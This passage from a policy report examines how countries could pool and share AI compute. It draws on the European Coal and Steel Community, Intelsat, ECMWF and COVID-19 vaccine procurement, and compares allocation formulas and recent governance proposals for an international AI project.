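Belgium and Italy insisted on a transitional period, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC)*. Belgian coal producers were among the treaty's opponents. The resulting agreement, the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, was attached to the treaty and tied the transition to both events and dates. The transition began with a preparatory period, in which the ECSC's High Authority consulted governments, companies and unions and surveyed the industry. The survey became the High Authority's *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953), dated a month before the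 coal market opened. National governments kept each power until the High Authority told them it was ready to take it over.

The coal market could open only once payments to weaker producers were in place. The High Authority had six months to arrange them, and only the Council of member governments could extend that deadline. The High Authority finished on time. The steel market was supposed to open two months after coal but took nearly three. A five-year transition then began, and most of the special arrangements were to end when it did.

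Countries with cheaper coal than average, chiefly West Germany, paid a levy to help countries with expensive coal. The levy could not exceed 1.5% of producers' receipts in the first year, and the limit fell every year after that. Italy could keep tariffs on steel and coke from other members, but had to reduce them on a schedule.

| Year of the transition | Highest levy, as a share of receipts | Highest Italian tariff, compared with the first year |
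|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 30% |
| Afterwards | None | None |

The Italian cuts started small and grew by five percentage points each time, which gave steelmakers most of their protection early on, while they were modernising.

Belgium got the most help. As long as total Community output held steady, Belgium did not have to cut coal production by more than 3% a year, or about 14% over five years. The levy brought Belgian coal prices down towards the common level, but the Belgian government had to pay at least as much in subsidies as it received from abroad. Belgium could also keep its coal market separate for the whole transition, and for up to two years longer if something unforeseeable happened. French mines, similarly, did not have to cut output by more than 1 million tons a year.

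Workers who lost their jobs because of the common market could get income support, retraining and help with moving costs. Their government normally had to match the Community's contribution. Companies that had to close could also get grants, but in narrower circumstances.

The drafters also expected companies to act before the rules applied. One of the new controls on investment exempted only projects with orders placed before 1 March 1951, seven weeks before the treaty was signed. The High Authority could act against mergers that companies had hurried through between signature and entry into force to escape its control.

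The transition ended on schedule in February 1958. Belgian coal was soon in trouble again as oil became cheaper, and at the end of 1959 the High Authority let Belgium partly close off its market. Still, none of the six members had left, and the tariffs were gone. Support that shrank every year had given weaker producers a reason to join but no permanent right to aid.

A similar levy for AI, set at 1.5% of the five largest American buyers' capital spending, would raise about $14 billion a year, more than all the public money Europe plans for its gigafactories. It could pay for computing time in countries with little compute, or compensate national data centres that lost customers to the pool. In the 1950s, the strong producers paid to bring in the weak ones and gained a larger market in return. But American cloud companies already sell to most of the world, so the pool would have to offer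 them something else.

### Intelsat

The satellite consortium Intelsat shows how members can replace a quick, unequal agreement with a more balanced one. In 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board, to build a worldwide communications network with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the satellites alone but wanted partners because it was behind the Soviet Union in space and wanted a popular success. It also wanted to reach developing countries and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that would serve mainly rich ones.

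Talks with a small group of allies led to interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the American law. The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) made Comsat the manager and gave it 61.0% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but the treaty's quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0.) Newcomers could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

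The allies still had some influence, because on 14 important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, Comsat needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Comsat also needed some European support. If the committee deadlocked for 60 days over certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, and Europe alone could no longer block those decisions.

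European governments accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system and because the agreement provided for a new negotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The US government then had to call a conference within three months, and members were to aim for a new treaty by 1 January 1970. That treaty had to protect existing investments and give every member a say in general policy.

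Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The new treaty took shape much more slowly. The first conference met in February 1969 and the second a year later, when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. To take effect, it needed acceptance from only two-thirds of the members, with at least two-thirds of the quotas, so slow parliaments could not hold up everyone else. Members reached that threshold in December 1972, and the treaty came into force on 12 February 1973, as the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records. Germany did not ratify it until July, though it had been applying the treaty provisionally since January.

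The treaty was more than three years late, so the interim rules stayed in force. This suited the United States, which had wanted to keep them for as long as it could. But the new treaty ended its majority by capping the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. The treaty also tied each member's investment to its use of the system. Comsat lost its role as manager, but the handover lasted until 1979, so the full change took 15 years.

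Intelsat's membership grew from 11 countries (COMSAT, 1978) to 109 by 1983. It later lost its monopoly, and much of its business went to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. A US Senate committee eventually argued that no competitor in a mature market should have the privileges of an intergovernmental body, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* nevertheless draws on Intelsat's early years in its detailed proposal for an AI consortium.

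### Why the members finished, and what AI lacks

Members of both organisations had good reasons not to stop halfway. France wanted secure supplies of German coal and a check on German industry, while West Germany wanted to escape the controls the Allies had imposed on it after the war. Both countries would have lost by returning to the old arrangements. In Intelsat, the United States had got most of what it wanted by the time the second negotiation began. It had chosen the type of satellite and reached the whole world before the Soviet Union had an international system. By 1971, it cared more about keeping its partners than keeping its majority.

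The American government also expected its technical lead to shrink, so it gave up control that it would probably have lost anyway. It currently has no such incentive with AI, because the American share of new compute is rising. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for a quick agreement if its dominance is growing. But America's allies have more bargaining power than they had over satellites, because of their place in the chip supply chain. That could get them better terms, but it could also lengthen the talks.

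Intelsat had very little to take over because no country had a civilian satellite network of its own, and its members owned the new network together from the first launch. An AI pool would face a large installed base of compute, most of it owned by private companies with customers to serve. Armed forces could also keep their own satellites without weakening Intelsat, but if they kept their own frontier compute, the pool would not cover some of the most worrying uses.

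New members made Intelsat more valuable to the old ones, because each new ground station was another place to call. A new member of a compute pool may bring money, electricity or engineers, but it also joins the queue for machine time. If it uses more capacity than it adds, the existing members are worse off. They then have less reason to welcome the newcomer, which in turn has less reason to trust them.

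AI compute differs from coal and telephone traffic most in how fast it grows. The Coal and Steel Community took 33 months to get from Schuman's proposal to an open coal market. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI compute would grow about 14-fold in that time. It would grow about 46-fold in four years, which is how long Intelsat's permanent treaty took to go from its first conference to taking effect. Coal mines and telephone traffic changed slowly enough for a five-year schedule to make sense throughout, but a five-year schedule for AI would end up having to govern a market more than 100 times its original size.

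Fast growth helps in one way, because old chips soon make up little of the total. The Community had to deal with old national industries for much longer, since a coal mine can last for decades. The hard part is getting the largest buyer to agree to the first large step, and then preventing it from keeping favourable interim terms by prolonging the talks, as Intelsat's rules allowed. A treaty could set the fallback in advance. If members had not agreed on permanent rules after two years, the leading member's votes would automatically drop to an agreed level and the pool's share of purchases would automatically rise to the next step.

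## Dividing the shared compute among members

A government that stops buying its own compute will want to know how much of the shared compute it can use. EuroHPC gives participating states machine time in proportion to what they pay, but a pool could also divide time by population or need, or sell it to the highest bidder. The rule will affect who joins. If the whole world pooled its AI compute, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would contribute about 72% of the compute. It would get about 72% back under a contribution rule, about 4% under a population rule, and roughly 0.5% if about 190 states got equal shares.

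### Seven rules and their loopholes

| Rule | Who gains | How a member could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Rich states and those that already own many chips | Overvalue what it brings in kind, such as land, electricity or old chips |
| Population | Large, poorer states | Claim time it cannot use and quietly rent it to a foreign company |
| Equal shares | Small states | Join as several members instead of one |
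| Need | States with little compute or ambitious plans | Hide its national compute and exaggerate its projects |
| Scientific merit | States with strong universities | Write proposals to please the reviewers, or split them up to avoid review |
| Auction | Rich states and large companies | Agree with other bidders to keep prices low, or buy time just to keep it from a rival |
| Reserve for safety research and poorer states | Whoever qualifies | Relabel ordinary development as safety research, or apply through a partner in a poor country |

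Of these criteria for dividing the compute, population is the hardest to fake, because most countries already publish census figures. Need is probably the easiest, because a developer can always find work for a larger cluster. A health ministry, by contrast, can work out its need for a vaccine by counting the people who still lack it and allowing a couple of doses for each. A pool that allocated compute by need could discourage inflated requests by charging members for time they requested but did not use. It would also have to find out how much compute each member had at home.

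Supercomputing centres often allocate computing time by scientific merit. At IT4Innovations, a Czech centre, independent reviewers score the largest requests. The smallest requests, which together make up 10% of the capacity requested, receive the average score without review, according to the centre's *Computing time allocation rules*. This saves reviewers a lot of reading, but a group with a weak project could raise its score by splitting the project into small ones.

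An auction would show how much each bidder values machine time, and the pool could share the revenue with members who were outbid. But the richest companies could buy all the time available. At the H200's rental price of about $4 an hour, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion for a full year, which the five largest American buyers together spend in a day and a half.

A reserve for safety research would need reviewers too, because much of this research consists of training and probing capable models, as ordinary development does. The pool could require anyone who used the reserve to publish their results, which would make the reserve less attractive to a company seeking an advantage over its rivals. But some findings, such as ways around a model's safeguards, may be too dangerous to publish.

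### A mixed formula

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shares a supercomputer with its member states and combines several of these rules. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025), the members get at least a quarter of the machine. Up to 10% of that share goes to special research projects. The centre divides 35% of the rest equally and 65% in proportion to what each state pays. It holds back a fifth of the special-project time for late applicants and projects that use up their allocation, according to ECMWF's *Special Project application*.

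A pool for AI could add population to the mix:

share = a × contribution + b × population + c × equal part, with a + b + c = 1

Each member's contribution and population are percentages of the pool's total, and the equal part is 100% divided by the number of members. The table shows three imaginary countries, with these parts weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Country | Contribution | Population | From contribution | From population | Equal part | Share of the compute |
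|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 36.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 45.3% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 18.0 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 36.3% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 18.3% |

Country A pays for 60% of the compute and receives 45.3% of it. It would get more compute by buying alone unless the pool's costs were at least 24% lower than its own. Joint orders for chips seem unlikely to bring a discount of that size, so Country A needs some other reason to join, such as a limit on what its rivals can buy.

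Country C has the opposite temptation, to stop paying. If it did, the pool would shrink from 100 units to 90, but Country C would still get 12.3% of the pool, or about 11 units, based on its population and membership. It would save 10 units of money and lose only about 7 units of compute. The formula therefore needs a minimum payment, perhaps a lower one for poor members, and a rule that suspends the shares of members who don't pay.

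Because part of the compute is divided equally among members, a country would get more by joining as two members. Country A would gain about 1.7 percentage points this way, or 5.8 if equal shares had the 35% weight that ECMWF gives them.

In the hypothetical worldwide pool, the same weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give the United States about 44.5% of the compute. It would lose nearly two-fifths of what it contributed, even though many other members would probably consider these weights generous to it.

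A pool can avoid part of this argument by sharing results instead of machine time. ECMWF may keep up to three-quarters of its supercomputer for its own work, which includes forecasts that all its members use. It also set aside a quarter of the machine-learning chips it bought in 2024 for a pilot project with its members. An AI pool could likewise train one model and give every member a copy. Copying costs almost nothing, so members would only have to divide the chips that run the model. But a member that wanted to train on secret data would still ask for its own machine time. And if the model had dangerous abilities, every copy would need guarding.

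### Chips or days

Compute is harder to divide than money because a large training run occupies one connected cluster for months. If the pool in the example owns a single cluster of 100,000 H100s, Country A's 45.3% of the year's chip-hours could mean about 45,300 chips all year or the whole cluster for about 165 days.

The table shows what this means for a training run that would take the whole cluster 90 days. It assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, though real clusters lose some speed per chip as they grow.

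| Country | Permanent slice | Length of the run on that slice | Days a year with the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45,300 chips | 199 days | 165 |
| B | 36,300 chips | 248 days | 133 |
| C | 18,300 chips | 491 days | 67 |

Countries A and B do much better with turns on the whole cluster, because each can finish in 90 days. Country C's turn lasts only 67 days, so it has to save its work and wait for its next turn. If its turn comes at the same time every year, it finishes 388 days after it started. That is still sooner than it would finish on its own slice, but Country C would do better to borrow 23 days from another member.

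The order of the turns matters too. If Country C goes last, it starts on day 299. If the world's compute kept growing at its recent rate, the cluster's share of it would have fallen by more than half by then. The members could change the order each year or give extra days to countries with later turns.

Services that people need every day, such as a translation system for hospitals, need a permanent slice of the cluster rather than turns on it. Most members would want both to train and to run models, so the pool could keep half the cluster in permanent slices and rotate the other half. Country A would then have about 22,700 chips all year and another 50,000 for 165 days.

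A share of a pool with several sites may be less useful than its size suggests. A member with 45.3% of the minimum capacity planned for Europe's seven gigafactories would have about 272,000 H100-equivalents, but they would be spread over so many sites that the member could lack a cluster big enough for the largest runs. A member could also receive its full share in old chips. ECMWF allocates its supercomputer, cloud and GPU clusters separately, and an AI pool could likewise allocate each generation of chips separately.

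### Queues, unused time and trading

ECMWF nominally spreads each state's time evenly over twelve months. When a state uses the machine very heavily, the centre may restrict it to twice its normal amount for the month. Under the same limit, Country A could use at most 91% of the AI cluster in a month, and Country C 37%, so no member could use the whole cluster for a month. To do large training runs, a pool would need a calendar of long blocks that members book well in advance. Small jobs could fill the gaps, and a member whose data was not ready on time would lose its days.

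Unused time at ECMWF goes back to the centre. If a research project still has a lot of time left by 30 June, ECMWF asks it to release the surplus to projects that are running short, according to its *Guidelines for the Handling of Applications from Member States for Computer Time* (2025). This keeps the machine busy, but it may also encourage people to run pointless jobs so as not to lose their time. Letting members save time for later would remove that temptation, but if all three countries saved half their time for a year, they would start the next one with claims on 150% of the cluster's capacity. The pool would therefore need a limit on how much each member could save.

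Members could also sell their machine time. At $4.00 per chip-hour, the cluster would rent for $9.6 million a day, so Country C's 67 days would bring in about $640 million. A poor country with few AI developers might well prefer the money. Like an auction, trading tends to move machine time to whoever can pay the most, but the money goes to the seller. This suits a pool meant mainly to spread the benefits of AI, but it would be a mistake if the aim were to slow a race, because Country A could raise its share to 63.7% by buying all of Country C's time. If no member could hold more than half the compute, Country A could buy only about a quarter of Country C's time. American export rules would restrict some sales anyway, especially to Chinese companies.

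### Emergencies

Members will want priority for urgent work, such as finding and repairing software flaws during a large cyberattack. An operator can interrupt another member's training run to make room for this work. The interruption delays the run but loses little work, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last saved copy.

It is difficult to stop members from claiming emergencies too often. The pool could cap emergency use at, say, 20 days a year and require a member to return a day and a half of compute time for each day it takes. A committee with no stake in the run that would be interrupted could decide which requests qualify.

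The host state may have emergency powers that override the pool's rules. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, advise governments to settle in advance what happens if a host invokes such powers, and how a country can leave the pool. The United States used such powers during the COVID-19 pandemic to make suppliers serve vaccine manufacturers before other customers.

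### How the EU divided vaccines

The EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines was a large test of dividing scarce goods among governments. In June 2020, the member states agreed to let the European Commission sign advance contracts on their behalf. The states would buy the doses themselves, and each would have access in proportion to its population, according to the Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020).

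The agreement barred states from starting their own advance purchases of the same vaccine from the same manufacturer. A state had five working days to opt out of a contract that included an obligation to buy, and could then negotiate for itself once the joint contract was signed. The ban was much narrower than exclusive purchasing, because states could still order from manufacturers that had no EU contract. The agreement set no penalty for breaking it.

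Some governments were tempted to make separate deals when supplies were short. In January 2021 the EU's health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides (2021), wrote to ministers that some states might have intended to do so. She reminded them that the ban was binding and warned that competing contracts could delay deliveries to everyone else. The EU's chief negotiator said that manufacturers would fill any new national orders only after the joint ones, according to Science|Business' *‘Our doses come first’* (2021). That may have discouraged governments more than the ban did, since a separate order would not have brought doses any sooner.

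The EU also took over an existing deal. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had been buying together since May 2020, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced that it would supply them with up to 400 million doses. Five days later, EU negotiators took over the talks on behalf of all 27 states, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). The final contract was also for 400 million doses, including options. The four countries had about half of the EU's population, so the population rule entitled them to about half of the doses. They gave up their claim to the rest when the vaccine did not yet exist and might have failed. Governments would probably also find it easier to pool orders for future chips than to share chips already in their data centres.

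The population rule was flexible. The European Commission's *Preparedness for COVID-19 vaccination strategies and vaccine deployment* (2020) says it applied "unless otherwise agreed". The Commission later said that it had proposed a strict division and the states had added the flexibility. States could decline doses, and others could take them. In one allocation of 200 million doses, Latvia gave up about 744,000, almost 90% of its entitlement. Those doses went to Malta, Denmark and the Netherlands, according to a table released by the Dutch Ministry of Health.

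By March 2021 this was causing resentment. In a letter on the Government of Slovenia's website (2021), six leaders complained that deliveries were not proportional to population. Member states then argued over 10 million Pfizer doses that were due to arrive early. Most wanted to send about 3 million extra doses to Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia, which had fallen behind. Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia refused to give up any of their shares, according to BloombergQuint's *Austria’s Fight Over Doses Threatens Europe’s Vaccine Solidarity*. The other 19 states gave up part of theirs, and the five received about 2.85 million doses in total. Austria got 199,000 doses instead of the 139,000 it had been offered, according to MalaysiaNow's *EU squabbles over 10 million doses of Pfizer vaccine* (2021).

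Local 10's *EU nations struggle to full show vaccination solidarity* (2021) reports that most governments thought the EU's vaccine-sharing system was working well and blamed some countries for relying too heavily on AstraZeneca. A compute pool could face the same problem if a member declined expensive new chips and then asked for help when its old ones fell behind. The pool could set in advance the price a member would pay to buy back a share it had declined.

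The worst disputes were with manufacturers. AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of 120 million, and the Commission sued. In June a Brussels court found that the company had intentionally broken the contract by not using two of its factories to supply the EU, a choice that gave priority to the UK. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The two sides settled in September on a new schedule that ran until March 2022.

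Four of the UK's five advance vaccine contracts explicitly gave it priority if demand exceeded supply, but none of the EU's eight did. The EU's supply did recover, largely through extra Pfizer deliveries, and by the end of 2021 it had received almost 952 million doses and fully vaccinated 80% of its adults. Some of its later contracts reduced the price of doses that arrived late. A compute pool would need both priority and late-delivery terms from the start, because a fair allocation formula doesn't help members while suppliers are sending the chips to other buyers.

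### COVAX and the rich countries' orders

COVAX, a global pool led by Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the World Health Organization and others, tried to do the same for the whole world. It aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million (48%), according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. The EU received almost the same number for its 448 million people. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that African countries got only 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they had expected from COVAX in the first half of 2021.

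COVAX's richer members paid for their own doses and were guaranteed enough to vaccinate 20% of their people. They could also buy directly from manufacturers, and many did. COVAX even encouraged them to treat it as insurance, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. A fifth of the doses that COVAX delivered in 2021 went to rich countries, because it had contracts with them.

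Separate orders also put rich countries ahead of COVAX in the queue. These countries reserved 83% of Pfizer's doses and 73% of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses, and had delivered just over 1 million of them by mid-May 2021. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* attributes COVAX's failure mainly to the separate deals.

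Itad, a consultancy that evaluated COVAX, says early orders by rich countries reduced COVAX's access to doses in the critical first months of 2021. But it also blames unclear responsibilities among the partners and shortages of cold storage, staff and money in the countries that received vaccines. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* points to patents that limited supply. India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, held back exports in spring 2021 during its own wave of infections. Early orders from rich countries also helped pay for factories, so banning them might have meant fewer doses for everyone.

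COVAX eventually delivered almost 1.8 billion doses to the members it subsidised and provided 74% of all doses in low-income countries, according to Gavi. But by the end of 2023, only 36.1% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

The comparison supports a rule against separate orders but doesn't prove that one would work. The EU restricted separate orders and filled its needs within a year, while COVAX allowed them and missed its target. But the EU was also far richer and had factories on its territory. Its joint purchase was also one of the separate orders by rich countries that put them ahead of COVAX in the queue. A pool of mid-sized states could likewise get ahead of a worldwide pool in the queue for AI chips.

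### A "GAVI for AI"

Gavi has helped poorer countries buy vaccines since 2000, and ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, wants something similar for compute. Its draft paper, *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, proposes a common fund that governments, technology companies and charities would pay into. The alliance could raise money early by issuing bonds against their long-term pledges. It would set up regional centres offering machine time and training, and countries would pay a growing share of the cost as they became richer. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) reports that the institute's director, Fabro Steibel, described three working groups at a panel in June 2025: one to raise money and account for it, one to decide what to buy, and one to decide how to share the compute.

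Buying compute resembles buying vaccines in some ways. Both markets have few sellers, and poor countries have little bargaining power with chip suppliers, as they once had little with vaccine makers. Compute is easier to deliver in one respect, because a researcher in Nairobi can use a cluster in Finland remotely, while vaccines need refrigerated transport.

But Gavi mostly buys established childhood vaccines, which rich countries already have plenty of. Frontier chips are more like the COVID-19 vaccines of early 2021, when everyone wanted the same doses at once. At the same panel, an OpenAI representative said the problem was not only unequal access, because "everyone needs more". An alliance might do better with older chips, although even those are in heavy use now. Gavi also attracted new manufacturers by promising them steady orders. Such a promise would have much less effect on advanced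 chips, because a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

Donors' motives also differ, because vaccinating people abroad helps protect people at home, while giving another country compute may help a competitor. A country that relies on a foreign cluster can also lose access overnight if the donor changes its mind, whereas a vaccinated person stays vaccinated. ITS Rio's regional centres would reduce that risk for their host countries, but neighbouring countries would still depend on the host's electricity and laws.

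Little money is available so far. Canada's development research centre and the British foreign ministry have committed $10 million to an "equal compute network", enough to rent about 285 H200s for a year at $4.00 an hour each. ITS Rio estimates that a three-month training run for a large language model would cost a company in a poorer country $70 million. At the same hourly rate, that would rent about 8,000 H200s for three months, less than 0.5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

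## Who owns and governs the shared compute

Besides agreeing how to divide machine time, countries that share compute need to settle who owns the chips, who runs the body that holds them, and what happens if members fall out. Six proposals from 2023 to 2026 address at least some of these questions. Most are primarily plans for building or restraining advanced AI, so they tend to give more detail on who controls the models than on who owns the hardware. They also differ on whether the United States should run the project, join it as one member among many, or stay outside.

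### Coalitions without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues want "AI bridge powers" to build frontier models together. They use the term for mid-sized economies that have good researchers, useful data and some compute, but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They do not name the members. In a count of known clusters from October 2025, they put the G7 countries other than the United States at a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. The count misses most of the world's chips, but it gives a fair idea of the gap.

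Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership whose members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive rights to the resulting models in proportion to their contributions. The work would take place at a few core facilities, which appointed managers would run under the member governments' oversight. The partnership could rent compute at first, but it would try to avoid depending on chips located in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them. The proposal doesn't specify a voting rule, who would own the pooled chips or the terms for leaving.

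Their cost estimates are low by the industry's current standards. They project that the hardware for the world's leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion. They reached these figures by simply extending past growth rates of 1.9-fold a year for hardware and 2.4-fold a year for training runs, and they advise caution. The figures also cover only one cluster and one run, while a leading developer may pay for several of each in a year.

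The compute that a partnership could use to train a frontier model has become less certain. In November 2025, five European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each were expected by 2027. The seven projects now planned can start with far fewer chips and will probably open later. Private customers will probably use most of the machine time, so the partnership would have to compete with them.

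In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a similar project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He wrote the essay after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. His coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. The UK, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he doubts they would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full votes.

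| What the money buys | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
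| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says his numbers may be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. If each chip has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, as IFP's figures imply for the B200, the project would have nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, about four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The budget is more than forty times the public money Europe plans for its gigafactories. The five largest American buyers would spend the same amount in about 200 days.

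The chips and data centres in Leicht's plan cost at least 13 times as much as the 2028 cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project. Much of the difference arises because Leicht counts experiments, repeated training and the AI agents that would write much of the project's code. Abecassis and colleagues hope that new research directions will let their partnership spend less than the Americans. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because a developer with more chips and researchers will probably find any better method first.

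Governments would own Leicht's project, but it would be organised like a private company. They could later sell part of it. Each government would appoint a senior official, a "project czar", to handle its relations with the project but not to run the research. The coalition would spread data centres across several members, absorb teams from companies such as France's Mistral, and take over government supercomputers that scientists now use. The coalition would not ban rival projects, though it might have to push firms in member countries to buy its models.

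The two plans also differ on what a partial success would be worth. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership that missed the frontier would still leave its members with better infrastructure, data and staff. Leicht considers second place almost useless. He argues that an inferior substitute will not protect anyone if Washington restricts the best models, and that importing them is cheaper if it doesn't. He seems to overstate this, since a hospital that lost access to American models would much prefer a year-old model to none. But he is right that a government spending $500 billion would have trouble defending a result it could have had for far less. He also predicts that none of this will happen, and expects some readers to take the plan as proof that sovereign frontier AI is unrealistic.

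### A project under American control

William MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, would put the United States in charge of a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry.

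Taiwan would not be a founder, although TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips there. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get discounted shares in return for providing chip factories.

| Holder | Share of the equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
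| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half in equal parts and half by population | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill gives no total budget, but he suggests that the world's largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders $150 billion in total. If countries in good standing received their 10% free, everyone else would pay about 11% more.

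The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop the models, and half of its compute would be in the United States. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved and could check that the model would not automate AI research. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would take almost five months to reach that limit. Members could still buy their own chips, since the limit applies to training, and the right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership. Outsiders that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that did not would lose all AI-related trade.

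MacAskill takes three main ideas from the satellite consortium Intelsat: a small founding group that can agree quickly, votes based on investment, and an interim treaty that members later replace. The interim treaty would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. This would also determine when the American majority came up for renegotiation, so appointments to the committee would be very political.

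The shared buyer could also help create the project. MacAskill suggests that democracies other than the United States could buy as many chips as possible and refuse to use them outside an international project. This might give them some bargaining power, but they would have to leave expensive chips idle or weaken the threat by using them elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues' count suggests they would also need to buy a great many chips before the US government noticed.

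### Monopolies on the largest training runs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single laboratory for the whole world. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computation. They hope that powerful countries such as the United States and China would lead the way, but any state could join. Member states would jointly support the laboratory and share its benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. Its staff would work in a closed facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

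MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If that failed, it would stop and wait for better methods. The proposal leaves others to design the ban that would enforce MAGIC's monopoly, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a draft treaty for such a ban.

The MAGIC paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's. At the same speed as before, 1,000 H100s could reach it in about two weeks, and renting them at $4 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million. A limit that low would now affect a great many ordinary companies and universities, and the paper proposes lowering it further as algorithms improve. Cloud companies would be relied on to block large training runs, while export controls and a directory of chips are meant to stop countries from building clusters outside the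 system.

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would go further by taking control of most of the chips that run models as well as those that train them. The idea comes from a 2026 forum post whose author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. It deserves less weight than a worked-out treaty, but it deals with abuse of power more directly than most other proposals.

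The IOCCR would gather frontier compute into a few closely monitored sites. At first, a strong executive modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community's High Authority would run it. Members would appoint the executive's leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. Each country's quota of compute would change over time to reflect population and need more closely, so that countries with an early lead did not keep it. A large enough minority of members could order a pause in AI development even if the executive objected. As trust grew, states would regain control of more of the compute, but only to run approved models under monitoring. The author does not explain who would pay for the chips or own them.

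### Governments as shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies, rather than a treaty body, develop AGI and own the chips. People, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares, and private investors could provide most of the money. He thinks established property law would be quicker to use than a new treaty and perhaps harder to break, and that a rival government with a stake in the company would have less reason to race against it.

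Different classes of shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while the others might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. He also suggests limiting any single country's holding, for example to 20%. A limit on shares but not votes would be nearly useless, because in a company with 1 billion Class A shares and 1 million Class C shares, 0.1% of the shares would carry half the votes.

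Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is zero when everyone owns the same amount and close to one when a single person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. However, the American project is a weak benchmark, because a pool that divided its benefits by population would score zero. Bostrom acknowledges that more inclusive designs are possible but doubts that governments would agree to them in time.

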